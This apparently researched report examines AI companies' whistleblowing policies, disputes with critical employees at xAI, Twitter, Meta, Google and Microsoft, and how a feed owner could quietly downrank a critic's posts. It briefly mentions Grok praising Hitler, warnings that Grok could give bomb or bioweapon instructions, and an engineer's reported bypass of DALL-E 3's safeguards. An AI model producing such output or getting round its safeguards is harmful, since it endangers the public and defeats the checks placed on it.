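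OpenAI's system is weaker once someone has reported a concern. The compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people have already considered the matter, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and AIWI found no way to appeal. The process is still better than the earlier one, in which concerns went through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the same lawyers would have had to defend the company.

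Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial for that reason. Anthropic has not published its broader policy, which covers breaches of the law and other company rules. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for two-way anonymity but none for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

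AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, lists OpenAI as the only one of six companies to have made its whistleblowing system public. None of the six publishes results, such as how many reports it receives or how many whistleblowers later left, so outsiders can't tell whether the systems work, and staff may not know either. AIWI's interviews suggested that many insiders didn't know or understand their company's system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on it. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably warier than their colleagues.

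The companies have made the least progress on protecting last-resort disclosures. OpenAI received 5 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, but the only such protection in its policy is an appendix describing EU law. When the institute asked whether its policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators and journalists, OpenAI chose the most favourable answer, then added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Google received 10, but that score depends on its own description of a policy the public cannot read.

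Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all received full marks for banning retaliation in writing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they keep that promise. The institute notes that OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and that the company gave sexual discrimination as the reason. These events are consistent with either retaliation or the reason OpenAI gave.

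### How xAI and Meta compare

Meta's written policies are not far behind the leaders'. It has an outside reporting line and a whistleblower policy that it shares with staff but not with the public. It is also developing a procedure that will let staff report catastrophic AI risks anonymously. These reports will go to an internal governance body, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who is an awkward recipient because many reports are likely to criticise the Chief AI Officer's own work. The institute concluded that Meta undermined its written policies by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

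xAI is far behind Meta. It has stated that staff can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies, which leaves out dangers that develop slowly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private. It did not return the 2026 survey, so the institute reused the older answers. The score of 1.0 therefore partly reflects secrecy, and xAI's staff may know of protections that the institute could not see. The institute also gave xAI an F for governance and accountability. In the overall ranking of nine companies, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.

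The ratings give little support to the idea that owning a platform makes a company treat whistleblowers worse. Meta and xAI own large social networks and have low scores, but Google owns YouTube and scores about as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral and DeepSeek own no platform, and they score 0.5 and 0, below xAI.

They also can't show whether a company would use its platform against a critic, because none of the 29 criteria covers this. xAI could earn full marks without promising that X will leave xAI employees' posts alone or refuse to help identify an anonymous account.

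## What has happened to staff who criticised a platform-owning employer?

Past disputes offer some evidence of whether a company would use its platform against a critic, which written policies can't settle. xAI, Twitter, Meta, Google and Microsoft have all come into conflict with staff who criticised them. Only some of these disputes concerned AI safety, but the others are still useful because a company willing to hide posts about its management or its politics could do the same to posts about its AI.

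### De Kraker's ranking of AI models

In a post on X on 8 February 2025 that did not concern safety, De Kraker ranked AI models by how well he thought they wrote code. According to Windows Central, he put three OpenAI models at the top, "all kind of tied", and placed Grok 3 just below them with the note "expected, tbd". Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google came lower.

xAI threatened to dismiss De Kraker over the supposedly confidential mention of Grok 3. He suspected that the company's real objection was to the ranking, though he admitted he was guessing. He resigned rather than delete the post. Musk replied "That's weird" to the resignation announcement, which suggests that he had not ordered the threat himself, but he controlled xAI and could have overruled whoever did. Al-Sibai, who covered the case for Futurism, found no sign that Musk had got De Kraker his job back, but noted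 that De Kraker might have turned down an offer.

After De Kraker refused, Musk could have had X remove the post, which makes the case a small test of platform power. xAI used only its power as an employer, and the post stayed up. De Kraker quoted it in his resignation post, and the technology press covered both posts.

### Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim's concerns were about AI safety, but he raised them inside xAI rather than in public. Before accepting a job there, he asked to speak to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, about how the company handled risk. He joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and built the software it uses to collect training data. In December 2024, xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to the co-founder Jimmy Ba.

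Kim alleges that he spent the next nine months pressing for more safety work. His account appears in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for him in a California court on 9 June. He says he warned that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025, he proposed testing it more thoroughly for biological risks and training it to refuse dangerous questions. He and Hendrycks also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently. Kim concluded that it did and sent a report to xAI's legal department in August.

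That July, Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code. Kim attributes the posts to clumsy instructions the company used to correct a supposed political bias, when it should have fixed how it trained the model. He moved to the safety team full-time after the episode.

Ba had led safety efforts at xAI. Kim says Ba told him that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that Ba misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene.

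Kim briefed Musk on the safety project on Friday 12 September 2025 and planned to present it with Hendrycks to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and suggested they part ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call and fired him. Hendrycks reportedly told Kim later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk asking to be reinstated and got no reply.

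The lawsuit relies mainly on California's whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. Kim's lawyers therefore had to present worries about AI as suspected crimes and breaches of statute. For weapons, they cite a federal law that bans giving out bomb-making information in some circumstances. For bias, they cite a California statute on AI policy and argue that xAI may have misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and fair. Kim also claims that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

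xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. No news outlet appears to have reported a formal answer or a ruling by early December 2026, so the public has heard only Kim's side.

The timing is the best evidence for Kim. Ba dismissed him one working day after he briefed Musk, and days before the presentation. But xAI had tolerated his complaints since December 2024, and could argue that it would have fired him much sooner if they were the reason. The outcome may depend on Hendrycks, who heard part of the dismissal. He is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit.

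Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, present Musk as someone who wanted proper safety tests and Ba as the manager who ignored Musk. That account may be true, but it also helps Kim's case. If Kim was asking for what Musk had already ordered, xAI can hardly call Kim disloyal, and Ba would have had something to hide. The account fits less well with Musk's failure to answer Kim's message. The lawyers also filed three days before SpaceX was due to list its shares, when the company had the most reason to avoid a scandal.

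Kim's case is the most serious allegation of retaliation over AI safety at a company that owns a social network, but he does not accuse anyone of using X against him. He posted a farewell there in October 2025 and took his detailed accusations to court eight months later. Lawyers routinely advise clients to reveal little before they sue, and Kim had his own reasons to be careful because he had just asked Musk for his job back, so the delay does not show that Musk's ownership of X deterred him.

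### The Twitter dismissals of November 2022

Musk had fired people for criticising him on his own platform before xAI existed, though none of these disputes was about AI. On 13 November 2022, just over two weeks after buying Twitter, he tweeted that its app was slow in many countries because it made too many requests to the company's servers. Eric Frohnhoefer, who had worked on the Android version for about six years, replied that this was wrong. Another user asked why he hadn't told Musk privately, and Frohnhoefer answered that Musk could have asked his questions privately too. Musk then tweeted "He's fired", and Frohnhoefer lost access to his laptop within hours, as Prakash recounted in *‘Bunch of cowards’* (2022).

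Musk tweeted, "I love when people complain about Twitter…on Twitter." A week later, Ben Leib, another Twitter engineer, tweeted that Musk had "no idea wtf he's talking about" and lost his job the same day. Engadget's *Twitter fired employees who publicly called out Elon Musk* named a third critic, the technical lead Sasha Solomon.

Musk then had a team search Twitter's internal Slack chats and its employees' tweets for criticism and draw up a list, according to Business Insider India, which cited The New York Times. At 1:30 in the morning on 15 November, Twitter emailed the people on the list that their "recent behavior" had violated company policy. Platformer's *Elon's paranoid purge* counted roughly two dozen of them and reported that some had only expressed sympathy for the three engineers. *Twitter fires employees after critical messages on Slack, workers say* (Ordonez and Grant, 2022)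 cited two former employees who said there were "dozens". Musk publicly made a sarcastic apology for "firing these geniuses". One engineer dismissed that week, Yao Yue, became the subject of a case at the National Labor Relations Board.

Twitter mostly punished these employees as any employer could, without using its control of the platform. Anyone can read public tweets, and most companies can search their own Slack. Musk announced Frohnhoefer's dismissal to more than 100 million followers, which was humiliating, but he could have done that before he bought the company. Frohnhoefer kept his account and retweeted Musk's announcement with a saluting emoji, according to *Despite praising free speech, Elon Musk fires Twitter engineers who criticize him* (Wagner, 2022).

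The Slack dismissals are the more worrying ones for safety speech. Wagner reported that Twitter's staff had not usually challenged their leaders in public, but had often done so on Slack and by email, sometimes in front of the whole company. Frohnhoefer told Forbes that people had felt able to criticise before Musk arrived and clearly no longer did. If xAI's staff remembered these dismissals, they had a reason to keep their worries about a model off Slack as well as X.

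### Meta

Meta's best-known dispute with a former employee was with Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook, and was mostly not about AI. She lost her job in 2017 and signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused Facebook's leaders of sexual harassment and of planning to help the Chinese government censor its citizens. Meta called the book a mix of old and false claims, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

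Meta went to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces the courts when a contract provides for it. The day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and disparaging the company. Wynn-Williams did not take part in the hearing. The arbitrator found that she had probably broken the agreement but did not decide whether her claims were true. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book entered the New York Times bestseller list at number one.

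In September 2025, the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had signed voluntarily and had not yet had to pay anything. Even an unpaid penalty could keep someone quiet, as OpenAI's unused power over vested shares did. OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement clauses after the public learned of them, but Meta went to an arbitrator to enforce one.

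Wynn-Williams's criticism extended to AI when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She claimed that Llama, the family of AI models that Meta lets anyone download, had helped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. This counts as safety speech because it concerned a risk from her former employer's AI, although it was a small part of her criticism. Meta dismissed the testimony as false.

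In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that a group of current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on child safety. They alleged that the company had brought lawyers into sensitive studies and encouraged researchers to describe their findings vaguely, so that damaging results would be harder for outsiders to obtain. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher on virtual reality, said his manager had him delete a recording in which a teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother. Meta said privacy law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality and related products since 2022.

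The researchers' complaint was about virtual reality, but the method they describe would work equally well on AI research. If a company controls how its researchers write up a problem, they have less to show the public, so the company has less need to control what they post.

In the other dispute, Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta after it dismissed him in February 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without proper controls, and that his managers had retaliated after he reported this to them and to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that he had distorted the facts. It also pointed out that the US workplace safety agency, which handles some whistleblower complaints, had rejected his. Baig raised his concerns internally, with regulators and finally in court, so his case resembles Kim's more than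 De Kraker's.

Meta has also removed criticism from an internal network it built for its staff. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that the company had deleted employees' posts criticising a new board member, Dana White, who runs a martial arts league. Some of the posts may have broken Meta's rules against insulting colleagues on the network. The posts were not about AI, but the incident shows that Meta will delete critical posts by its staff when it considers the forum a workplace. There is no comparable evidence that it removed Wynn-Williams's supporters from Facebook or Instagram.

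### Google

Google's most famous case involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that large language models absorb prejudices from the text they learn from, use a great deal of energy and write so fluently that people trust them too much. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine. These risks were less dramatic than the ones Kim raised, but they still came from the employer's own technology.

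In November 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising Google's diversity efforts and its handling of her paper. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

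Google gave separate reasons for opposing the paper and for ending her employment. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Google said it ended her employment at once because of her message to the mailing list, which it considered unfit for a manager. That makes it hard to attribute her departure to the paper alone. However, Google tried to stop the paper before she wrote the message, so her complaint about suppressed research doesn't depend on whether she resigned or was fired.

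Gebru told her story on Twitter, which Google did not own, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most widely cited criticisms of language models. By then Google had dismissed Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

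In July 2022, Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had published conversations with it on Medium, an independent blogging site, and spoken to The Washington Post. Google said his claims were unfounded and that he had repeatedly broken its rules on confidentiality and data security. His case is harder to classify because he was worried about harm to the AI rather than from it, which is not safety speech in the usual sense. In responding to all three people, Google relied on review before publication, its rules on confidential data and its power to end their jobs, and did not need YouTube.

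### Microsoft

In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft also used in its products. Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI. After further research, he decided that the problems were more serious than he had first thought. On 14 December, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's non-profit board to withdraw the model until the company had fixed it.

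Jones told his managers about the letter himself. Shortly afterwards, his manager passed on a demand from Microsoft's lawyers that Jones take it down. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he did so "reluctantly". According to GeekWire, the manager said the lawyers would follow up with a justification. Jones asked for it repeatedly over the next month but never received it.

Microsoft may have had a respectable reason for wanting Jones's letter deleted. It was OpenAI's main partner and had an observer on its board, so a public letter from its own engineer was awkward. Companies also generally prefer to fix a flaw before anyone publicises it. Microsoft and OpenAI later said the technique he reported did not bypass their safety filters. Jones told WHDH that he still didn't know whether Microsoft had delivered the letter to OpenAI's board or "simply forced me to delete it to prevent negative press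 coverage".

AIWI recounts that after deleting the letter, Jones wrote to US senators, met staff of the Senate's commerce committee, and sent further letters to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and to Microsoft's board. By March 2024 he was also complaining about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's own image tool, and CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun to block some of the prompts he had criticised. He still worked for Microsoft at that point, so the company had made him take down a post but had not fired him for it.

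Microsoft could in principle have had LinkedIn remove the letter, but it went through his manager instead. xAI had likewise made its demand to De Kraker rather than to X.

In May 2025, during a dispute over Microsoft's business with the Israeli military, employees found that emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" or "genocide" were not reaching their colleagues, or arrived late. The Verge reported that Microsoft confirmed it had taken measures to reduce political emails. The company said that some people had emailed tens of thousands of colleagues who had not asked for such messages, and that staff could discuss politics in an opt-in forum.

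The protesters objected partly to the sale of AI services to the military, but their argument was about a customer and a war, and hardly about whether Microsoft's models were safe. It is also normal for employers to limit mass emails. According to the protesters, however, the filter also caught messages to individual recipients, so someone who tried to warn a single colleague might not have known that the message had failed to arrive.

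The email filter is the measure in these disputes that most resembles downranking on a social network. Microsoft could use it because it ran its own email, as nearly every large employer does or can arrange to do. OpenAI or Anthropic could just as easily filter staff emails containing "biological weapons".

### Did any company turn its public platform against the speaker?

None of these cases shows a company removing or hiding an employee's post on a public platform, or suspending the account behind it. Microsoft's filter and Meta's deletions affected internal systems. In the other cases, the companies relied on dismissal, contracts, lawyers or review before publication. These cases do not include X's treatment of critics who never worked for Musk.

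The demands on De Kraker and Jones suggest why. When an author deletes a post, the company doesn't have to involve the platform's moderators or explain which rule the post broke. Outsiders may also think the author had second thoughts. Such a demand only works on people who want to keep their jobs, so xAI lost its leverage when De Kraker resigned. If Musk's companies habitually used X against staff, that was an obvious time to do it, yet his post stayed up long enough to make the news.

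This is moderately good evidence that open removal is rare, but the sample is skewed. The press hears about people who refuse, sue or complain, and seldom about an engineer who quietly deletes a post within the hour. An employee whose post reached half the usual audience might blame the post rather than suspect downranking. The disputes are therefore much better evidence about dismissals, which are hard to miss, than about downranking.

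| Case | AI safety? | Channel | What the company did | Reason it gave | Power used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Kraker, xAI, 2025 | No | X | Told him to delete a post or lose his job | Confidentiality | Employer |
| Kim, xAI, 2025 | Yes | Internal reports and meetings | Dismissed him | Project "not working out", by his account | Employer |
| Frohnhoefer, Leib and Solomon, Twitter, 2022 | No | Twitter | Dismissed them | None in detail | Employer |
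| About two dozen staff, Twitter, 2022 | No | Slack and Twitter | Searched for criticism and dismissed them | Breach of company policy | Employer |
| Wynn-Williams, Meta, 2025 | Mostly no | Book | Obtained an arbitration order | Non-disparagement agreement | Employer, through a contract |
| Child safety researchers, Meta, 2025 | No | Internal research, then Congress | Allegedly restricted and deleted research | Privacy law, for the deleted recording | Employer |
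| Baig, Meta, 2025 | No | Internal reports and regulators | Dismissed him | Poor performance | Employer |
| Posts about White, Meta, 2025 | No | Internal forum | Deleted posts | Rules of the forum | Employer, on its own internal network |
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Yes | Research paper and internal email | Told her to withdraw the paper, then ended her employment | Quality of the paper; conduct as a manager | Employer |
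| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Partly | Internal files | Dismissed her | Moving confidential files | Employer |
| Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Unclear | Medium and the press | Dismissed him | Confidentiality and data security | Employer |
| Jones, Microsoft, 2023 | Yes | LinkedIn | Told him to delete a letter | None, by his account | Employer |
| Staff protesters, Microsoft, 2025 | Mostly no | Company email | Filtered messages | Unwanted mass emails | Employer, on its own internal system |

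## Can a platform owner hide a critic's post without being caught?

A platform owner can't easily hide a deletion or a suspension, but downranking is much harder to spot. X, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all choose which posts to show each user and in what order, and the author of a downranked post sees only that fewer people responded.

### How a ranked feed decides who sees a post

X (2026) describes how its main feed, called For You, works in documentation that it updated in May. Each time someone opens the feed, X's software goes through roughly these steps:

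1. It looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts the user recently liked, answered or shared.
2. It collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of X.
3. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from people the user has blocked or muted.
4. A model derived from Grok estimates how likely the user is to respond in each of 15 ways, such as liking the post, replying to it or blocking its author.
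5. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.
6. It picks the posts with the highest scores and removes any that count as spam, violence and so on.

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. To illustrate, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. (These numbers are invented, because the documentation doesn't give the real ones.) The model predicts that a user has a 5% chance of liking an engineer's warning, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of blocking the engineer. The score is then

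0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 − 0.0005 × 50 = 0.125.

If the last post that fits in the feed scores 0.10, the user sees the warning, which scores 0.125. If the owner secretly halved the engineer's scores, the warning would fall to 0.0625 and drop out of the feed. It would also drop out if the model's estimated chance of a block rose from 0.05% to 0.2%, which would lower the score to 0.05. That could happen without any interference if the owner's fans tend to block his critics. The engineer would see a fall in views in both cases.

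### Where an owner can intervene

| Intervention | What the author notices | How an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the post | The post is gone | Compare with a saved copy |
| Suspending the account | The author can't post | Visit the profile |
| Lowering the post's score | Fewer views | Internal records, or view counts for many posts |
| Slowing or blocking links | An error message, or nothing if links are only slow | Click the link and time it |
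| Excluding the account from search | Nothing, unless someone looks for it | Search from another account |

Twitter had tools for quietly limiting an account's reach before Musk bought it. In December 2022, the journalist Bari Weiss published internal screenshots, which Musk had let her obtain, showing that the previous management had tagged some accounts "Do Not Amplify" or "Search Blacklist". X's published code still had rules for a "do not amplify" label in 2025, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), but the code doesn't include what triggers the label.

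### What X's published code leaves out

When Musk released much of Twitter's ranking code in March 2023, he promised that outsiders could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would show people. One label in the code identified tweets by Musk himself, and others identified Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and the company soon deleted them. But Wiedemann's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes the earlier code as revealing a preference for Musk's posts. Measuring how changes affect the owner's posts does not itself boost them, but it gives engineers an obvious reason to avoid changes that hurt them.

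Bekavac and Mayer examined X's published code after a September 2025 update. It ran to about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. They found 13 places where the code depended on something X had withheld, including the main ranking model. All 30 weights in the scoring formula were set to zero in the published version, with the real values stored elsewhere. The code also included filters for posts that Grok had labelled as spam, but it didn't define spam, so an outsider can't tell whether the label might apply to an xAI engineer's complaint.

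They also found leftover filters from 2023 against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors' sites. The 2025 version of the For You feed didn't use these filters. The filters show that Twitter's engineers had at least prepared to interfere in this way, but not that the company ever used them.

X published a new, Grok-based system in January 2026, and Musk promised monthly updates with detailed notes, according to PPC Land (2026). The May release includes a model that outsiders can run, but it is a miniature version. X also says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". That may well improve the feed, but it makes favouritism harder to find. A preference the model learned from its training data would be spread across millions of numbers, instead of appearing in a line of code that anyone could spot, such as one that multiplied Musk's scores. Outsiders also can't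 confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

### Owners who have intervened for their own benefit

The most striking report describes Twitter boosting its owner's posts rather than hiding a critic's. In February 2023, Platformer reported that Musk wanted a fix after his tweet about the Super Bowl received about 9 million views and one by President Biden received 29 million. Around 80 people worked on the problem overnight, and Twitter began multiplying the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. Many users then found their feeds full of his tweets. Musk denied that Twitter had boosted them above normal levels, citing his likes and views over the previous six months.

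If Platformer was right, an owner can change how posts are ranked within hours. But dozens of people knew about the change it reported, and the story was public within two days. Quietly lowering the ranking scores of one engineer's posts would require far fewer people. Any of them who talked to a reporter would be taking the same risk as the engineer, since X and xAI now belong to the same company.

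In 2024, Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, looked for a subtler boost. They compared engagement with Musk's posts and with those of other prominent accounts before and after 13 July, when Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. They studied more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, while the comparison accounts gained less. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts.

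The researchers concluded only that the pattern "may indicate" a change in the algorithm. That caution was sensible, because 13 July was also the day a gunman shot at Trump. Interest in political posts would have jumped anyway, especially posts by a famous billionaire who had just taken a side.

Musk's companies have acted much more openly against journalists and competitors. On 15 December 2022, Twitter suspended about ten journalists, including reporters for The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN. Most had written about Twitter's ban on an account that tracked Musk's private jet. Musk said they had endangered his family and broken a rule, introduced the day before, by revealing his location. Several replied that they had only reported on the tracker. The suspensions made news around the world, and Twitter lifted most of them within days.

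That same week, Twitter banned users from promoting their accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon and several other sites, but dropped the rule almost immediately. In April 2023 it stopped people from liking or reposting tweets that linked to Substack, a newsletter site that had just announced a competing service. Musk accused Substack of downloading Twitter's data to build a copy, which Substack denied. That August, The Washington Post found that X was delaying links to The New York Times, Facebook, Substack and some other sites by about five seconds, which anyone could check with a stopwatch. X offered no explanation, and the delays started to disappear within hours of the report.

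It is harder to tell whether X also showed posts with such links to fewer people. Tangermann, in Futurism, described a Semafor analysis of two posts by Barack Obama. One linked to The New York Times and reached fewer than 800,000 users, while the other linked to Politico and got nearly 13 million views. Two posts prove little, since people may have cared more about the subject of the Politico post.

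A general penalty on links is better established. *Revealing The Secret Power (2024)* used view counts for more than 40 million posts and found that posts with links to other sites could get up to eight times fewer views, whatever their politics. In November 2024, Musk advised people to put links in a reply rather than in the main post, which he said would stop "lazy linking". AI researchers often publish long warnings on blogs and link to them from X, so this penalty would shrink the audience for safety speech even if nobody designed it with AI in mind.

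### Critics of Musk who lost their audience

The closest parallel to a downranked employee is the case of three far-right commentators, Anastasia Maria Loupis, Laura Loomer and Owen Shroyer, who attacked Musk in December 2024 for supporting visas for skilled workers. Thompson (2025) analysed their accounts in *They Criticized Musk on X. Then Their Reach Collapsed* and found that daily views of their posts fell steeply soon afterwards. Loupis had been getting hundreds of thousands of views a day. According to Futurism, she opened a new account to test her suspicions, and it quickly drew far more views than the old one.

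The timing is suspicious, and the new account suggests that the old one was under some sort of penalty. But the penalty could have come from other users. Musk wrote during the dispute that an account's reach would decline significantly if many more paying users muted or blocked it than liked its posts. That fits X's published formula, and Musk's admirers had good reason to block people attacking him. Loomer also said that she had lost her verification badge, which X's ranking model took into account. Three conspicuous falls in reach also don't show how many other critics kept their audience.

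An xAI engineer who criticised Musk on X could lose readers in the same way, without anyone at X deciding to punish the engineer. The effect on the public would be much the same as if someone had, but it would be unfair to call it censorship by the employer.

### Meta

In 2021, The New York Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved Project Amplify, which used Facebook's News Feed to show people positive stories about Facebook. Facebook tested it in three American cities. The company said it had labelled the items as coming from Facebook and had not changed how the feed ranked other posts.

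Three years later, Facebook blocked links to the Kansas Reflector, a local news site, on the day the site published a column criticising Facebook. When the journalist Marisa Kabas republished the column on her own site, Facebook blocked links to that too. Meta apologised and blamed a security error that it said was unrelated to the criticism. An automated filter that wrongly flagged the column's text could explain both blocks, so Meta's account is plausible. The Reflector discovered the problem quickly because its readers got warnings when they tried to share its articles. Readers would have seen no warnings if Facebook had only lowered the links' scores.

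Meta has given academics more help than X has. During the 2020 US election, it let them switch randomly chosen, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), this substantially changed what people saw but hardly changed their attitudes. The experiment measured the effect of ranking as a whole, so it couldn't show whether Meta buried posts by its critics.

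### Why an employee could not easily tell

Nobody appears to have documented a case of a platform downranking a safety post by an employee of its owner. No audit appears to have covered AI employees as a group. An employee would also struggle to detect downranking without help.

Suppose an xAI engineer posts a critical thread on X and it gets half the usual views. Views vary widely from post to post, so assume that their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.2. About 28% of the engineer's posts would then get half the typical number of views or fewer by chance, so the thread's low count wouldn't show that X had hidden it. A single post would have to fall below roughly a tenth of the typical number to look unusual at the conventional 5% level.

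The engineer could instead compare many posts from before and after the thread. A halving lowers the logarithm by 0.693. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of posts needed in each period is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ 0.693² ≈ 47.

Someone who posts three times a week would need almost four months of posts before the thread and another four months after it to detect a modest cut in views. If X had cut the engineer's views by 90%, about six posts in each period would be enough. An owner who wanted to avoid detection would therefore choose a modest cut, although it would also suppress less.

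Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else changed. Over eight months, X will probably alter its algorithm, and the engineer may gain or lose followers and write about different subjects. Comparing the engineer's view counts with those of colleagues who posted on similar subjects but didn't criticise xAI would help account for some of these changes.

Collecting more data can also produce misleading evidence of suppression. Ibrahim and Girmay tracked 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts, checking view counts hourly for most of April 2026. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, one side of each dispute seemed to be suppressed, and the calculated odds against chance were so high that they were practically meaningless. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. Hourly readings of the same video mostly repeat one another,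 and the accounts that seemed disadvantaged had more followers, which lowered their views per follower. The study could rule out moderate or large suppression of one side, but its method couldn't detect a penalty on a single video.

Some studies have tested accounts directly, for instance by checking whether they appear in search results. One study, cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts before Musk's takeover. It found that hidden bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. This is reassuring about search exclusion, but these tests don't detect lower scores.

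### What the European Union's rules could uncover

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users its reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, even covertly, or suspends their accounts for content it considers illegal or against its terms. The Act protects users in the EU, so an xAI engineer in Paris could rely on it but a colleague in California could not. The United States has no equivalent, and platforms' First Amendment rights would restrict any law on ranking.

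The case of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, shows that the duty to give reasons can work. In October 2023, he shared an article criticising the European Commission's advertising for a proposed law on child abuse material. Other people then told him they could no longer find his account in X's search. X eventually said that an automated system had wrongly connected his post with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the law by failing to give him proper reasons. Even so, he learned of the restriction from other users and had to sue to enforce his rights.

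The duty to explain has two gaps that would matter to an employee. A platform doesn't have to explain ordinary ranking, so it could claim that a post did badly because its ranking model predicted that few people would like it. It also doesn't have to explain restrictions on deceptive commercial spam, so it could mislabel a critic's post as spam, by mistake or on purpose, and give no explanation. An owner who wanted to hide a critic's post would presumably send no notice even when the law required one, and someone would still have to discover the violation.

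Researchers might discover it, because the Act lets them ask the largest platforms for publicly accessible data. Researchers vetted by national regulators can also ask for internal data on risks such as threats to free expression. For a suspected case of downranking, the most useful records would be a post's score before and after each adjustment and any labels on its author. Researchers could then see the penalty itself, which would largely avoid the statistical problem. Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted status by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026).

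Public data is much less useful for detecting whether a platform has hidden a post. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit that used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed people, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because their authors had too few followers. A little-known engineer's warning could easily be among them. The tools also omitted most of the platforms' moderation signals, including flags for downranked posts.

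X has resisted even this limited access. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for obstructing researchers, running an inadequate advertising archive and selling misleading verification badges. X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US government applied to intervene on their side (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

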